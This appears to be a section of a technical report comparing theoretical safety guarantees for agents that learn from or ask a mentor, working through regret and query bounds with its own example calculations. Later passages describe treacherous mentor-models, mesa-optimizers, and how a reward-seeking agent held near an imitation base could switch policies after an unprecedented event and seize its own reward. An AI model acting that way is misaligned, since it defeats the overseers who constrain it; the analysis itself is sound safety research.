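The weighting method, a version of the standard learning algorithm Hedge, limits how often the agent proposes something the mentor would not do. The distance check limits the harm from each wrong proposal that passes it. A proposal passes only if the mentor has taken the same action for an input within ε^(1/n) of the current one, so by local generalization the action carries at most Lε^(1/n) more risk than the mentor's own.

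Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−2n/(2n+1)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, there are then at most T^(1/(2n+1)) wrong proposals, and each adds at most T^(−2/(2n+1)) of risk. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, that is at most 100 wrong proposals with an added risk of up to 1 in 10,000 each, or 1% in total (own calculation). Longer runs allow more wrong proposals, but the maximum risk from each shrinks faster, so the maximum total risk falls.

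In the latest version of the paper, Theorem 5.2 gives these bounds for two actions, up to constant factors:

- **Multiplicative regret:** dL/(σμ₀) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T
- **Additive regret:** dL/σ × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T
- **Queries:** T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + D)

The mentor's payoff has a lower bound, μ₀, which must be above zero. D is the expected value of the greatest distance between any two inputs, raised to the power n. The factor σ matters only for smooth inputs. With more than two actions, the agent runs a copy of the algorithm for each action, which multiplies the regret and query bounds by the number of actions.

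### How often the agent asks

With the chosen ε, the probability of a routine query is exactly T^(−1/(4n+2)), which gives the following values (own calculation).

| Dimensions of the input | T = 10^6 | T = 10^9 | T = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 13% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 72% | 61% | 52% |

The agent makes these queries in addition to those about unfamiliar inputs. The probability stays the same in every round, so the agent asks less often only when the designer plans a longer run. A designer who doesn't know T in advance can restart the algorithm with a doubled T each time it runs out of rounds.

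Even with ten-dimensional inputs, which is not many dimensions for a medical image, an agent would ask for help about half the time in a run of a trillion rounds. The regret bound also falls very slowly. If every factor apart from T is 1, the bound for ten dimensions does not fall below 1 until T reaches about 4 × 10^41 (own calculation). The agent also has to go through its whole list of policies in every round, and with a VC dimension of 10, one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, that list can contain about 10^56 policies (own calculation). Plaut and colleagues call this time requirement "hefty" and hope that known shortcuts from standard online learning will reduce it.

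The paper also describes a simpler algorithm for one-dimensional inputs, which does not need the inputs to be smooth. It divides the range into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and reuses the answer for later inputs in the same interval. After it has used an interval a certain number of times, it cuts the interval in half and asks again in any half that has no answer yet. The intervals start at length 1/g, where the designer chooses g. If the mentor's answer is constant on each of at most K segments of the range, the additive regret is at most 2LKT/g². The number of queries is at most g times the spread of the inputs, plus 4g.

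These bounds have explicit constants, so a designer could calculate with them. For example, with a single threshold (K = 2), L = 1, inputs between 0 and 1, and a billion rounds, keeping the agent's added risk to 1% requires at most 3.2 million queries, or 0.32% of the rounds (own calculation). The result covers only inputs that a single number can describe.

### A mentor can be consistent without being good

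The theorem assumes that the mentor follows a fixed, deterministic policy, that this policy belongs to the known class and satisfies local generalization, and that the mentor's payoff never falls below some positive μ₀. Only the last assumption directly concerns the quality of the mentor's decisions, and it excludes very little. A mentor with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in every round satisfies it, though the chance of getting through 20 rounds without a catastrophe would be about one in a million (own calculation).

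In the X-ray example, a mentor who ignores every spot satisfies all four assumptions, provided that no spot is certain to be fatal. The mentor's answer is always the same, so the left side of the local generalization inequality is zero and the inequality holds for any L. No policy is easier to learn, so the agent soon ignores every spot too, and its regret is small.

A mentor who operates only on spots above 5 mm ignores those between 3 and 5 mm that would be safer to remove, but is otherwise as good as possible. This mentor is never worse than the one who ignores every spot, yet violates local generalization. At 5 mm, ignoring a spot is about 0.67 percentage points riskier than operating. If one spot is just below 5 mm and another just above, using the mentor's answer for the smaller spot on the larger one adds about that much risk, however close their sizes are. No L can therefore satisfy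 the inequality for every such pair (own inference).

More generally, if the encoding does not separate the inputs, the mentor may switch between two actions only where both are about equally safe. A mentor who always takes the safest action meets this condition as long as the risk of each action changes gradually. Plaut and colleagues prove that if no action's payoff changes by more than L per unit of distance, an optimal mentor satisfies local generalization with constant 2L. If the mentor switches in the wrong place, finding a very similar stored input no longer limits the harm when the agent makes a wrong proposal near 5 mm. The bound on the number of wrong proposals grows with T, so the resulting bound on the added risk also grows instead of going to zero (own inference).

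A single error can cause the same problem. Suppose the mentor follows the safest policy, except that they would ignore one 8 mm spot but operate on an 8.001 mm spot. Ignoring the larger spot too would add about 1.67 percentage points of risk, so L must be at least 16.7 per millimetre, about 5,000 times its value without the error. The regret bound is proportional to L and shrinks like T^(−1/3) for one-dimensional inputs. The run would therefore have to be more than 100 billion times as long to bring the bound back to its old level (own calculation).

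A different encoding could make the assumption hold by placing the misjudged spot far from its neighbours. The agent would then have to treat that spot as unfamiliar even though it looks almost identical to others. An encoding that did this for every error would have to reflect where the mentor goes wrong, which the designer doesn't know (own inference).

The agent can't detect a bad mentor because it never observes payoffs. Plaut and colleagues present this lack of feedback as an advantage. The agent's behaviour depends on the mentor's policy but not on the payoffs, so the bounds hold at once for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. But the agent would also behave the same whether a given mentor policy were excellent or deadly (own inference).

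### A safe mentor who earns little

Payoffs in this model measure only safety, so a mentor who never causes a catastrophe has the highest possible payoff, however little reward they earn. Plaut and colleagues allow a "suboptimal" mentor, but they mean one who takes unnecessary risks.

The theorem is strongest for a perfectly safe mentor. The product of the mentor's payoffs is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the multiplicative regret is minus the logarithm of the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe. As T grows, the agent's chance of causing any catastrophe during the run goes to zero.

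Suppose the mentor in the three-action version of Kosoy's example always plays c, which is safe but earns only half as much reward as a. Whenever a policy on the agent's list proposes a, the agent has no stored input for which the mentor played a, so it asks, and the mentor plays c. The agent never plays a or the trap b (own inference). Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, it stays safe but earns no more than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues listed maximizing reward as future work on the slides for their conference talk. They took this up in a later paper, which also handles actions that change the agent's state and is discussed in the next section.

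### A mentor with a small risk in every round

Suppose each of the mentor's actions carries a one-in-a-million risk. If the mentor's policy is fixed and regular enough, the theorem applies. But the agent has learned to act as the mentor does, so it runs the same risk in rounds when it doesn't ask. The exposure formula must therefore use the total number of rounds instead of the number of queries, and asking less often doesn't reduce the exposure.

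This mentor has a 0.37 probability of avoiding catastrophe for a million rounds, but only a 0.00005 probability for ten million (own calculation). Over runs this long, the choice of regret measure matters. In an earlier version of the paper, Plaut and colleagues defined regret as the mentor's product of payoffs minus the agent's, without logarithms. For each definition, the table shows the agent's lowest possible chance of avoiding catastrophe if its regret is at most 0.01 (own calculation).

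| Rounds | Mentor's chance | Agent's chance, difference of products | Agent's chance, difference of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.0% | at least 98.0% | at least 98.0% |
| 1 million | 36.8% | at least 35.8% | at least 36.4% |
| 10 million | 0.0045% | at least 0% | at least 0.0045% |

At ten million rounds, the difference between the products can't exceed 0.00005, whatever the agent does. Even an agent that deliberately caused a catastrophe in the first round would meet the earlier definition's bound, though its regret would be infinite under the logarithmic definition. Plaut and colleagues point out in a footnote that the difference of products becomes trivial when the mentor's own chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero, and they use logarithms in both the published paper and their slides.

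Additive regret also keeps its meaning in long runs. It adds up the extra risk the agent takes in each round, so a bound of 0.01 allows one extra percentage point of risk in total, however dangerous the mentor is. Additive and multiplicative regret are almost equal when payoffs are close to 1, but they differ for drastic mistakes. If the mentor's payoff in some round is 0.5 and the agent takes a certainly fatal action, additive regret rises by only 0.5, while multiplicative regret becomes infinite. The multiplicative bound therefore needs μ₀. Plaut and colleagues choose ε small enough that a wrong proposal lowers the payoff by at most half of μ₀, which keeps the agent's payoff above zero.

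Both measures limit only the risk that the agent adds to the mentor's. In the X-ray example, if every spot is large enough to need an operation, even the best possible mentor has a 1% risk of catastrophe per patient, and the probability of treating 1,000 patients without a catastrophe is about 0.004% (own calculation). An agent with almost no regret would have no better chance.

Plaut and colleagues recognize that the strength of their guarantee depends on the mentor. They interpret the requirement that μ₀ be positive as meaning that the mentor "cannot be abysmal", but argue for a much higher standard in practice. High-stakes applications should have a mentor who is "almost always safe", with μ₀ close to 1, and if no such mentor exists, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether".

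The longer the run, the closer to 1 the mentor's payoff in each round must be. A mentor with a payoff of 0.999 per round has a 0.005% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 rounds. Keeping the mentor's total risk to 1% over a million rounds requires a risk of about one in 100 million per round (own calculation). The theorem sets no such standard, since its bounds are only twice as large for a mentor with μ₀ at 0.5 as for a perfect one.

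### How the agent reuses a wrong answer

A noisy mentor does not follow a fixed policy, so the theorem does not apply. If no input ever occurs twice, the mentor's answers do fit some fixed policy that includes the errors, but this does not make the theorem apply. A policy class that allowed errors in any pattern would have an infinite VC dimension, and local generalization would fail wherever a harmful error occurred among correct answers (own inference).

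The algorithm still runs with a noisy mentor, and an example can show what happens to a wrong answer. Spot sizes range from 0 to 1, and the mentor means to operate on every spot above 0.3. With a million rounds, a routine query has a probability of 10%, and two inputs count as similar if they differ by at most 0.0001. This report calculated all the figures in this example.

Early in the run, a spot of size 0.6 arrives. The agent draws a policy that operates only on spots larger than 0.7, so it proposes to ignore this one. It has no stored case in which the mentor ignored a similar spot, so it asks the mentor. The mentor means to operate but presses the wrong button, and the agent stores a case in which the mentor ignored a spot of size 0.6.

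Before the slip, the agent would have asked whenever it drew a policy that proposed ignoring a spot of about this size, but now it ignores the spot without asking. This continues from then on because the agent never deletes a stored answer. A correct answer for an even more similar spot does not prevent it, because the distance check considers only stored inputs for which the mentor took the proposed action. Local generalization does not limit the harm either, because the mentor's intended policy does not ignore spots of this size.

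If sizes are evenly spread, about 200 of the million spots will be within 0.0001 of the misjudged one in size. The agent repeats the mistake only if it also draws a policy that proposes ignoring the spot, which becomes less likely as it learns. A wrong answer to a routine query lowers the weight of each policy that disagrees with it by only about 0.7%, and the many correct answers soon outweigh it. If all thresholds start with equal weight and the spot is misjudged in the first round, the agent repeats that mistake about 0.4 times on average.

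One lucky slip could make Kosoy's agent permanently discard the true hypothesis, whereas Hedge only lowers a policy's weight. This section's agent is instead vulnerable to errors in its stored answers, because it treats each one as certain. A later section covers query algorithms that allow for noisy answers.

The noisy mentor is more dangerous during the queries themselves. The agent makes about 100,000 routine queries in this run. With a slip rate of 1 in 10,000, the mentor makes about ten catastrophic slips, and the chance of none is about 0.005%. A mentor who handled every round alone would make about 100. With ten-dimensional inputs, the agent would make about 720,000 routine queries and the mentor an expected 72 slips, little more than a quarter fewer than the mentor would make alone.

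## Asking for help when actions change the state

The online-learning guarantee evaluates the agent on whatever inputs arrive, even if the agent's own earlier actions caused them. A driver who accelerates now will reach the next bend at a higher speed, and the guarantee compares agent and mentor only at that speed. It also ignores reward. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) addresses both gaps. It proves that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe, as Plaut and colleagues defined it in 2024, also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor in any Markov decision process, including one with traps. The proof still requires a form of local generalization, stricter than the one in the earlier model. The latest version adds Zhu as a fourth author and has a new title (*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking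 for Help*) and different bounds.

### Two runs from the same start

The agent acts for T steps and can earn a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward from working alone for T steps, minus the agent's expected total reward in a separate run of T steps from the same starting state.

Under this benchmark, a trap adds to the agent's regret at every step the agent spends there. Suppose the agent goes to Hell at the first of 10,000 steps, where it earns 0, while the mentor goes to Heaven and earns 1 per step. The agent's regret is then close to 10,000. If the comparison restarted from each state the agent reached, the same mistake would add at most 1 to its regret (own calculation).

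Kosoy's bound also compares the two from the beginning, but Plaut and colleagues object that it describes what happens as the discount factor approaches 1, not as time passes. They know of only one other regret bound on reward that relies on outside help, by Maillard and colleagues in 2019, which in the worst case grows as fast as T.

Avoiding catastrophe doesn't by itself bring reward, since a car that never moves is safe but useless. The theorem holds because the 2024 definition requires more than safety. The agent never observes payoffs, so its regret must be small for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, and the proof can therefore choose payoff functions unrelated to danger.

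### Bad states and bad actions

The proof splits regret into two parts. Write s_t for the agent's state at step t, a_t for its action, s^m_t for the state the mentor would have reached alone, π^m for the mentor's policy and r for the reward. The two parts are the expected values of:

- **State-based regret:** Σ r(s^m_t, π^m(s^m_t)) − Σ r(s_t, π^m(s_t))
- **Action-based regret:** Σ r(s_t, π^m(s_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t)

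State-based regret measures how much worse the mentor would do in the states the agent has reached than in the mentor's own states. Action-based regret measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent has reached.

The avoidance guarantee gives an upper limit R on additive regret. If the reward function satisfies local generalization, the proof can use the reward function as the payoff function, so action-based regret is also at most R.

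For state-based regret, the proof fixes a set of states for each step and defines the payoff as the probability that the next state is in that set. The agent's actions must then be almost as likely as the mentor's to lead there. The small differences add up over the steps to at most R, so at every step, the agent's probability of being in any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most R. Since one step's reward is at most 1, the agent loses at most R per step, or TR in total, from being in different states than the mentor.

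Total regret is therefore at most (T + 1)R. If R is 0.01 over 10,000 steps, the agent loses at most about 100 units of reward out of a possible 10,000 (own calculation). Since R goes to zero as T grows, total regret is sublinear in T.

The first version also describes an environment in which the agent earns reward only if it survives T dangerous steps. Regret there is T times the difference between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's. Regret is sublinear only if that difference goes to zero, so the strict standard for avoiding catastrophe is necessary in this environment.

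### The bounds in the latest version

With n, d, σ and D as in the previous section, the latest version gives these bounds, up to constant factors:

- **Regret:** L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)
- **Queries:** T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + D)

The term 1/σ disappears if the policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension. The agent asks for help less often than in the first version, but its regret bound is weaker. In a run of a million steps with one-dimensional states, the chance of a routine query falls from 10% to 3.2%, while the factor in the average regret per step that depends on the run length T rises from 1% to 3.2%. With ten-dimensional states, the agent still makes a routine query at 53% of steps. If every factor apart from T is 1 and the 1/σ term is absent, the ten-dimensional regret bound is uninformative for runs shorter than about 10^44 steps (own calculation).

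Making fewer queries reduces the risk from the mentor's mistakes, but the risk can still be large. The one-dimensional agent makes about 31,600 routine queries in a million steps, so a mentor with a slip rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 96% chance of causing a catastrophe (own calculation).

### Why the mentor must be consistent

The mentor may be suboptimal but, as in the earlier model, must follow a fixed, deterministic policy from a class the agent knows. The latest version doesn't need this assumption for the first step of its argument, which shows that an agent can learn from occasional queries even if an adversary chooses the mentor's answers at random. But the error bounds typical of online learning grow like √T, which is too fast for the later steps. To get a bound that grows like log T, Plaut and colleagues assume that a single policy in the class matches every answer the mentor gives.

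The limit on added risk is still the number of wrong proposals times the most harm each can do. For a million steps and one-dimensional states, ignoring constants and logarithms, there are now about 32 wrong proposals, each adding a risk of at most L/1,000, or 0.03L in total. If the mentor instead departed at random from any fixed policy in 1% of steps, even the best prediction would be wrong about 10,000 times, and the same multiplication would give 10L. That figure grows with T, so the guarantee is lost (own calculation).

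A consistent mentor, even a perfect one, can still fail the new form of local generalization. The 2024 condition compares the safety of two actions, while the new one compares the probabilities of the states that follow them. If the mentor's actions for the current state and for a similar state are both applied to the current state, the probabilities they give to any set of next states may differ by at most L times the distance between the two original states.

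Suppose a surgeon operates on spots larger than 3 mm, the size at which operating and ignoring are equally risky. If the choice affects only whether the patient survives, the surgeon can meet the condition. But if an operation also keeps the theatre occupied for an hour, the two actions always lead to different next states, however close the spot is to 3 mm. Then no L is large enough to meet the condition, even though the surgeon's cut-off is the safest possible (own inference).

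Plaut and colleagues accept that the condition may fail when states record only physical orientation, but argue that it should hold when states are described in enough detail. The general theorem in the paper's first version required a similar condition on rewards, but the final theorem in the latest version does not.

### A safe driver in a fast car

The two ways of scoring the mentor can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent. All the figures in the following example are this report's own calculations.

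A car can travel at 80 or 130 km/h. The mentor always drives at 80 and never crashes. If the mentor found the car at 130, they would brake hard, which causes a crash 30% of the time and otherwise brings the speed back to 80. A more skilled driver would ease off, with a 2% risk of a crash. Speeding up from 80 to 130 carries no immediate risk. Each step before a crash earns 1, and each step after it earns 0.

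Suppose an agent speeds up at the first of 1,000 steps and from then on does exactly what the mentor would do.

| Measure | Mentor | Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no crash, scoring both in the agent's states | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Chance of no crash, each driving alone from the start | 100% | 70% | 30 percentage points |
| Expected reward, each driving alone from the start | 1,000 | about 701 | about 299 |

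In every state the agent reaches, its crash risk is no higher than the mentor's would be. Speeding up was harmless at the time, and at 130 the agent braked just as the mentor would have, so all 299 units of regret are state-based. The mentor has a perfect record only because they have never had to slow a car from 130.

The 2025 theorem rules out this agent by using a different payoff function, the probability that the car is not at 130 after the next step. Holding 80 has a payoff of 1 and speeding up has a payoff of 0, so this agent has a regret of 1 at the first step. An agent whose regret is at most 0.01 for every permitted payoff function has at most a 1% chance of ever speeding up by its own choice. If it then brakes as the mentor would, its total crash risk is at most 0.3%. The local generalization condition is easy to meet here because the two speeds are far apart.

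The theorem therefore doesn't assume that the mentor can handle a car at high speed, because it shows that the agent is unlikely ever to put the mentor in that situation. But the agent has to stay close to the mentor's own path. Even if driving at 130 were perfectly safe for a skilled driver and earned more reward than driving at 80, the agent would still have to drive at 80 nearly all the time.

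An avoidance guarantee that covered only crashes would not give this protection, because the agent in the table crashes no more often than the mentor would in the same situations. The full theorem doesn't help either if somebody hands over the car when it is already going 130. Both runs then start at that speed, both have a 70% chance of avoiding a crash, and regret is zero.

### The mentor's slip rate in inherited situations

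With this algorithm, the mentor is especially likely to face a situation they did not create. The agent queries the mentor when it has no stored answer for a similar state, and it has none the first time the car reaches 130. The agent rarely departs from the mentor's path, but when it does, it therefore tends to query the mentor when the mentor's experience is least relevant.

A few such queries can carry more risk than all the others combined. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 31,600 routine queries in the earlier calculation came when the car was travelling at 130 km/h, each with a 30% chance of a crash, and the rest carried no risk. The mentor's average slip rate would be 3 in 10,000, and the chance of finishing the run without a crash would be about 1 in 80,000 (own calculation). A slip rate estimated from the mentor's ordinary driving would be zero.

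In the model, the mentor also acts at once and sees the complete state. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a real mentor may be unavailable or slow to respond, and that the agent may not observe everything. Either problem would be worse in a fast car. A later section reports how people perform when a machine hands them control.

### Agents that learn from the whole history

The guarantee for Kosoy's agent avoids this gap because it requires the no-trap condition to hold in every state. The driver in the example would brake hard at 130, where easing off is safer, so the driver fails this condition even if the car never exceeds 80.

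Cohen and Hutter's agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent are more exposed to this problem, because no theorem guarantees that they stay near the path the mentor would have taken. They maximize reward, so they may leave that path whenever a familiar alternative yields more reward. This happened in the example of the tank, which an agent had almost emptied before its mentor drew water.

With several mentors, the difficulty can arise even if each is safe alone. Suppose the Golden Handcuffs agent has two equally likely mentors, the cautious driver and a racing driver who holds a steady 130 km/h without risk and earns more. The event E is that somebody brakes hard above 120 km/h. Neither mentor would ever cause E when driving alone.

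At first, the agent's optimizing policy will not exceed 120 either, because that too is a simple event without precedent. But once the racing driver has exceeded 120 often enough, the optimizing policy may do so too, and the regret theorem requires the agent to catch up with the racing driver at nearly every step. The agent then spends most of its time at 130. It still sometimes hands over to a random mentor, and whenever the cautious driver takes over at that speed, they immediately cause E. After ten such handovers, the chance of a crash is about 97% (own calculation).

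A mentor caused E, not the optimizing policy, so this outcome does not contradict Corollary 6. It does violate the assumption that no mentor would ever cause E. Ebtekar and Cohen leave open whether mentors can meet that assumption when they inherit the results of other policies' actions, and their proofs do not limit how dangerous an inherited situation can be.

A designer would therefore need evidence about mentors who take over from the agent and from one another. Showing with 95% confidence that the slip rate in such handovers is below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 independent handovers without a slip (own calculation). Those trials would have to include the situations that the finished agent creates, and these may not exist until the agent has learned to create them.

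## Agents that imitate their mentor

A noisy mentor violates the assumptions of Plaut and colleagues' theorems and makes any condition on support useless. An agent can handle such a mentor better if it learns how often the mentor takes each action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed such an agent in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The agent seeks no reward and tries only to match its mentor's action probabilities.

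Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the environment restarts. In Cohen and colleagues' setting, it never restarts, and both the environment and the mentor may be random and depend on the whole history.

### Acting where the plausible models agree

The imitator starts with a countable list of models of the mentor, which must include the true one. It updates their probabilities only when the mentor acts. At each step, it keeps every model whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of that model and all more probable ones. The designer chooses α, and the imitator keeps more models when α is smaller.

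The imitator then sets its probability of taking each action to the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the mentor with the remaining probability, θ. The table shows one step with two plausible models, the second of which is true (own calculation).

| | Action a | Action b | Action c |
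|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Model 2 (the true mentor) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Imitator acts by itself | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Mentor acts after a query (θ = 10%) | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Total | 66% | 33% | 1% |

As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator chooses each action no more often than the mentor would. It also queries the mentor with probability θ, which adds θ times the mentor's probability of that action. The action's total probability is therefore at most 1 + θ times the mentor's (1.1 times if θ is 0.1), and never more than double. The safety results all depend on this bound.

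The true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior probability. The designer should therefore set α a few orders of magnitude below w, but has to guess w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general guidance on how to guess it.

The rule also limits the harm from a treacherous mentor-model, one that predicts the mentor perfectly until some moment and then predicts a harmful action. Such a model can trigger a query, but it can't make the imitator act unless every other plausible model predicts the same action. The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the paper, presents this as a way to limit what "mesa-optimizers" (parts of a learned system that pursue goals of their own) could accomplish.

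### How often the imitator asks

By Theorem 1, if the imitator has A actions to choose from, the cubes of its query probabilities over an endless run have an expected sum of at most

s = A(24/w + 12)/α³.

The probability of querying the mentor therefore goes to zero, but the total number of queries may be infinite. The expected number of queries in T steps is at most s^(1/3) × T^(2/3) (own derivation), so it can grow about as fast as the number of exploratory steps the Golden Handcuffs agent takes.

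Suppose there are ten actions, w is ½ and α is 0.005, which keeps the chance of losing the true model to 1%. Then s is 4.8 billion. The limit on queries falls below the number of steps only after 4.8 billion steps, and after a trillion steps it is still 17% of them (own calculation). Because α has to be smaller than w, s grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and suggest that having the mentor act for a while at the start could raise w.

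The paper's toy simulation needed far fewer queries than the theorem allows. The mentor recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who each leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The list contains about half a million mentor-models, and α is 10^−14. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator made an average of 487 queries and no client left. If all the models start out equally likely, s is about 2 × 10^50 (own calculation), so the theorem would have allowed a query at every step.

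### The theorem about unlikely events

Theorem 5 compares two ways of running the first t steps. Let M be the probability that some bad event happens if the mentor takes every action. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the true model stays in the top set, is at most

t²s / (log(t²s/(27M)) − 3 log log(1 + (t²s/M)^(1/3)/3))³,

with natural logarithms. The chance of losing the true model, at most α/w, comes on top. The theorem also requires the environment and the mentor to be "fair", meaning that neither reacts to whether the imitator or the mentor chose earlier actions. A mentor who grows less attentive because the imitator rarely asks is not fair (own inference).

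The bound is 0 if M is 0 and falls towards 0 as M does, so the theorem allows the mentor some chance of causing a catastrophe. But suppose that chance is 1 in 10,000 over a million steps. With s at 4.8 billion, the imitator's bound is about 5 × 10^16, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only if M is less than e^(−(t²s)^(1/3)), which in this case is about 10^(−7,300,000). Even when M is that small, squaring it cuts the bound only to about an eighth (own calculation).

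The bound is this weak because M describes the whole run. A disaster that takes one careless action becomes at most twice as likely under the imitator. If a disaster takes 20 unlikely actions in a row, each action may become up to twice as likely, which would make the disaster about a million times as likely (own calculation). Theorem 1 also limits the number of queries only on average, and the disaster might happen in the rare runs where the imitator queries the mentor far more than usual.

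### A bound from the slip rate

A stronger assumption about the mentor gives a much more useful result, which this report derives from the same inequality. Suppose the mentor's slip rate is at most p in every situation the imitator might reach. At each step, the chance of a catastrophic action is then at most (1 + θ)p. Over T steps with an expected Q queries, the imitator's chance of catastrophe is at most

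p(T + Q) + α/w.

Q can't exceed T, so the first term is at most 2pT. If p is 1 in 10 billion, a mentor working alone for a million steps has a risk of up to 0.01%. The imitator's risk is at most 0.02%, plus 1% for losing the true model. Lowering α to 0.00005 would reduce that 1% to 0.01% but multiply s by a million (own calculation).

The imitator's guarantee weakens gradually as the mentor becomes more likely to take a fatal action. If the mentor's probability of taking one rises from zero to one in a billion, the bound for the imitator rises from zero to at most two in a billion per step. The same change removes all protection under a condition on the mentor's support, the set of actions the mentor might take, because that condition doesn't account for how likely each action is.

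Unlike the lifetime theorem, the simple bound requires the slip rate to hold even in situations the mentor inherits. The driver from the previous section never exceeds 80 km/h but would brake dangerously at 130, where the slip rate is 30%, so the simple bound is useless. But the driver's lifetime chance of a crash is zero, and by Theorem 5 the imitator never crashes while the true model is in the top set, because it never speeds up. If the driver accidentally sped up once in a million steps, the imitator would do so at most twice in a million (own calculation).

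### The three mentors

The theorems cover a noisy mentor if the list includes a model with the right amount of noise. At first, the imitator may be safer than such a mentor. Suppose it finds two models plausible. In one, the mentor always plays a. In the other, which is true, the mentor plays the fatal action b 1% of the time. The imitator never chooses b itself. It queries the mentor at 1% of steps, and the mentor then plays b 1% of the time, so the risk per step is 1 in 10,000. Over 100 steps, the imitator has a 1% chance of disaster, compared with 63% for the mentor working alone (own calculation).

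This advantage disappears if the mentor plays b and someone survives to continue the run. The flawless model's probability then falls to zero, and the imitator itself starts playing b 1% of the time. If the list had contained only flawless models, the mentor's mistake would have ruled out all of them, and the theorems would not apply. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that an imitator would still rarely cause harm if the closest model on its list rarely did, but they leave the question open.

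A mentor who occasionally makes catastrophic mistakes is dangerous to an imitator even between queries, because the imitator, like Plaut and colleagues' agent, learns to make such mistakes as often as the mentor does. The reward-seeking agents can at least learn not to repeat a mistake that lowers their reward.

A suboptimal mentor limits what the imitator can earn. In the three-action example, the mentor plays the best action 1% of the time and otherwise plays c. Kosoy's agent learned from this mentor to earn 1 at every step, but the imitator only comes to match the mentor's average of 0.505 (own calculation). In the coin-flip example, the imitator would flip a fair coin, while Cohen and Hutter's agent plays extra heads.

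Imitation is appealing partly because the agent doesn't try to outperform its mentor. In a later paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even very advanced programs trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction, and reply to six arguments to the contrary. But a designer who wants an agent to outperform its mentor has to add a search for reward.

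### Seeking reward while staying close

A popular compromise, common in the training of language models, is to let the agent seek reward but limit how far its policy may depart from a trusted one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If x ranges over possible sequences of actions, the divergence of the agent's policy π from a base policy β is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/β(x)).

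With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. The divergence is large if the agent often does things that the base policy would rarely do, and infinite if the agent might do something that the base policy never would.

Suppose first that the base policy is the mentor's true policy. The table shows the highest probability the agent can give an event without exceeding a KL budget for the whole run (own calculation).

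| Mentor's chance of the event | 1 nat | 10 nats | 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 7% | 58% | 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | 4% | 39% | 74% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agent would make the event this likely only if that raised its reward. Still, with a KL budget of 1 nat, a mentor 100 million times safer lowers the agent's maximum risk only from 16% to 4%. A KL budget therefore also gives a guarantee that improves gradually as the mentor gets safer. This guarantee is much weaker than the slip-rate bound for the pure imitator, because the agent can use its whole budget to make one event more likely.

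### Why closeness to an imitation can fail

Designers don't have the mentor's true policy, so they train a model to predict it and use the prediction as the base. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a 2025 conference paper by Cohen and colleagues, explains why this is dangerous.

Even if the agent and the mentor are both close to the imitation, the agent can still be infinitely far from the mentor, because KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose the mentor never takes a certain action but the imitation gives it a probability of 0.5%. The imitation still predicts the mentor very well. An agent identical to the imitation has zero divergence from it, but sometimes takes that action, so its divergence from the mentor is infinite.

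The two mentor-models in the first table give a similar case. If they are equally likely, a Bayesian imitation averages them and gives action c a probability of 5%. A reward-seeking agent can then play c with certainty at a KL divergence of about 3 nats from the imitation, even if Model 1 is true and the mentor would never play c (own calculation). Giving c some probability was correct because the true model was unknown, but the agent can exploit it.

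Theorem 1 of this paper shows how easily an agent can exploit the imitation in unprecedented situations. The imitation starts with every mentor policy that a program can describe and gives shorter programs more probability. Its hypotheses therefore include, for each mentor-model, a modified copy that behaves identically until some event E happens and then seeks reward. As in Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem, data from before E can't make the copy less likely relative to the original. That theorem uses copies of the environment, which make the agent more cautious, whereas the copies here predict that the mentor will stop being cautious.

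When E happens, an agent can switch to a nearly reward-maximizing policy at a cost in bits of at most

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ).

Here d is a constant, U is the reward objective, E is the event, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that describes x. The last term is the description length of the product of v and ξ, where v is the value that the new policy must exceed and ξ is the probability that the imitation gave to the history so far. Cohen and colleagues admit that this term is harder to interpret, but v is adjustable, so a suitable choice may make the product simple. If the total is 28 bits, the switch uses about 19.4 nats (own calculation), however long the agent follows the new policy.

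The agent can imitate the mentor until E happens, using almost none of its budget, and save the rest for the switch. More training data increases the budget needed for the switch only by leaving fewer simple events that have not happened before. The complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

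The theorem shows only that a nearly reward-maximizing policy fits within a modest budget. This leads to catastrophe if such a policy is harmful and the agent is capable enough to find it. The policy might be harmful, for example, because the agent could earn the most reward by taking control of its own reward.

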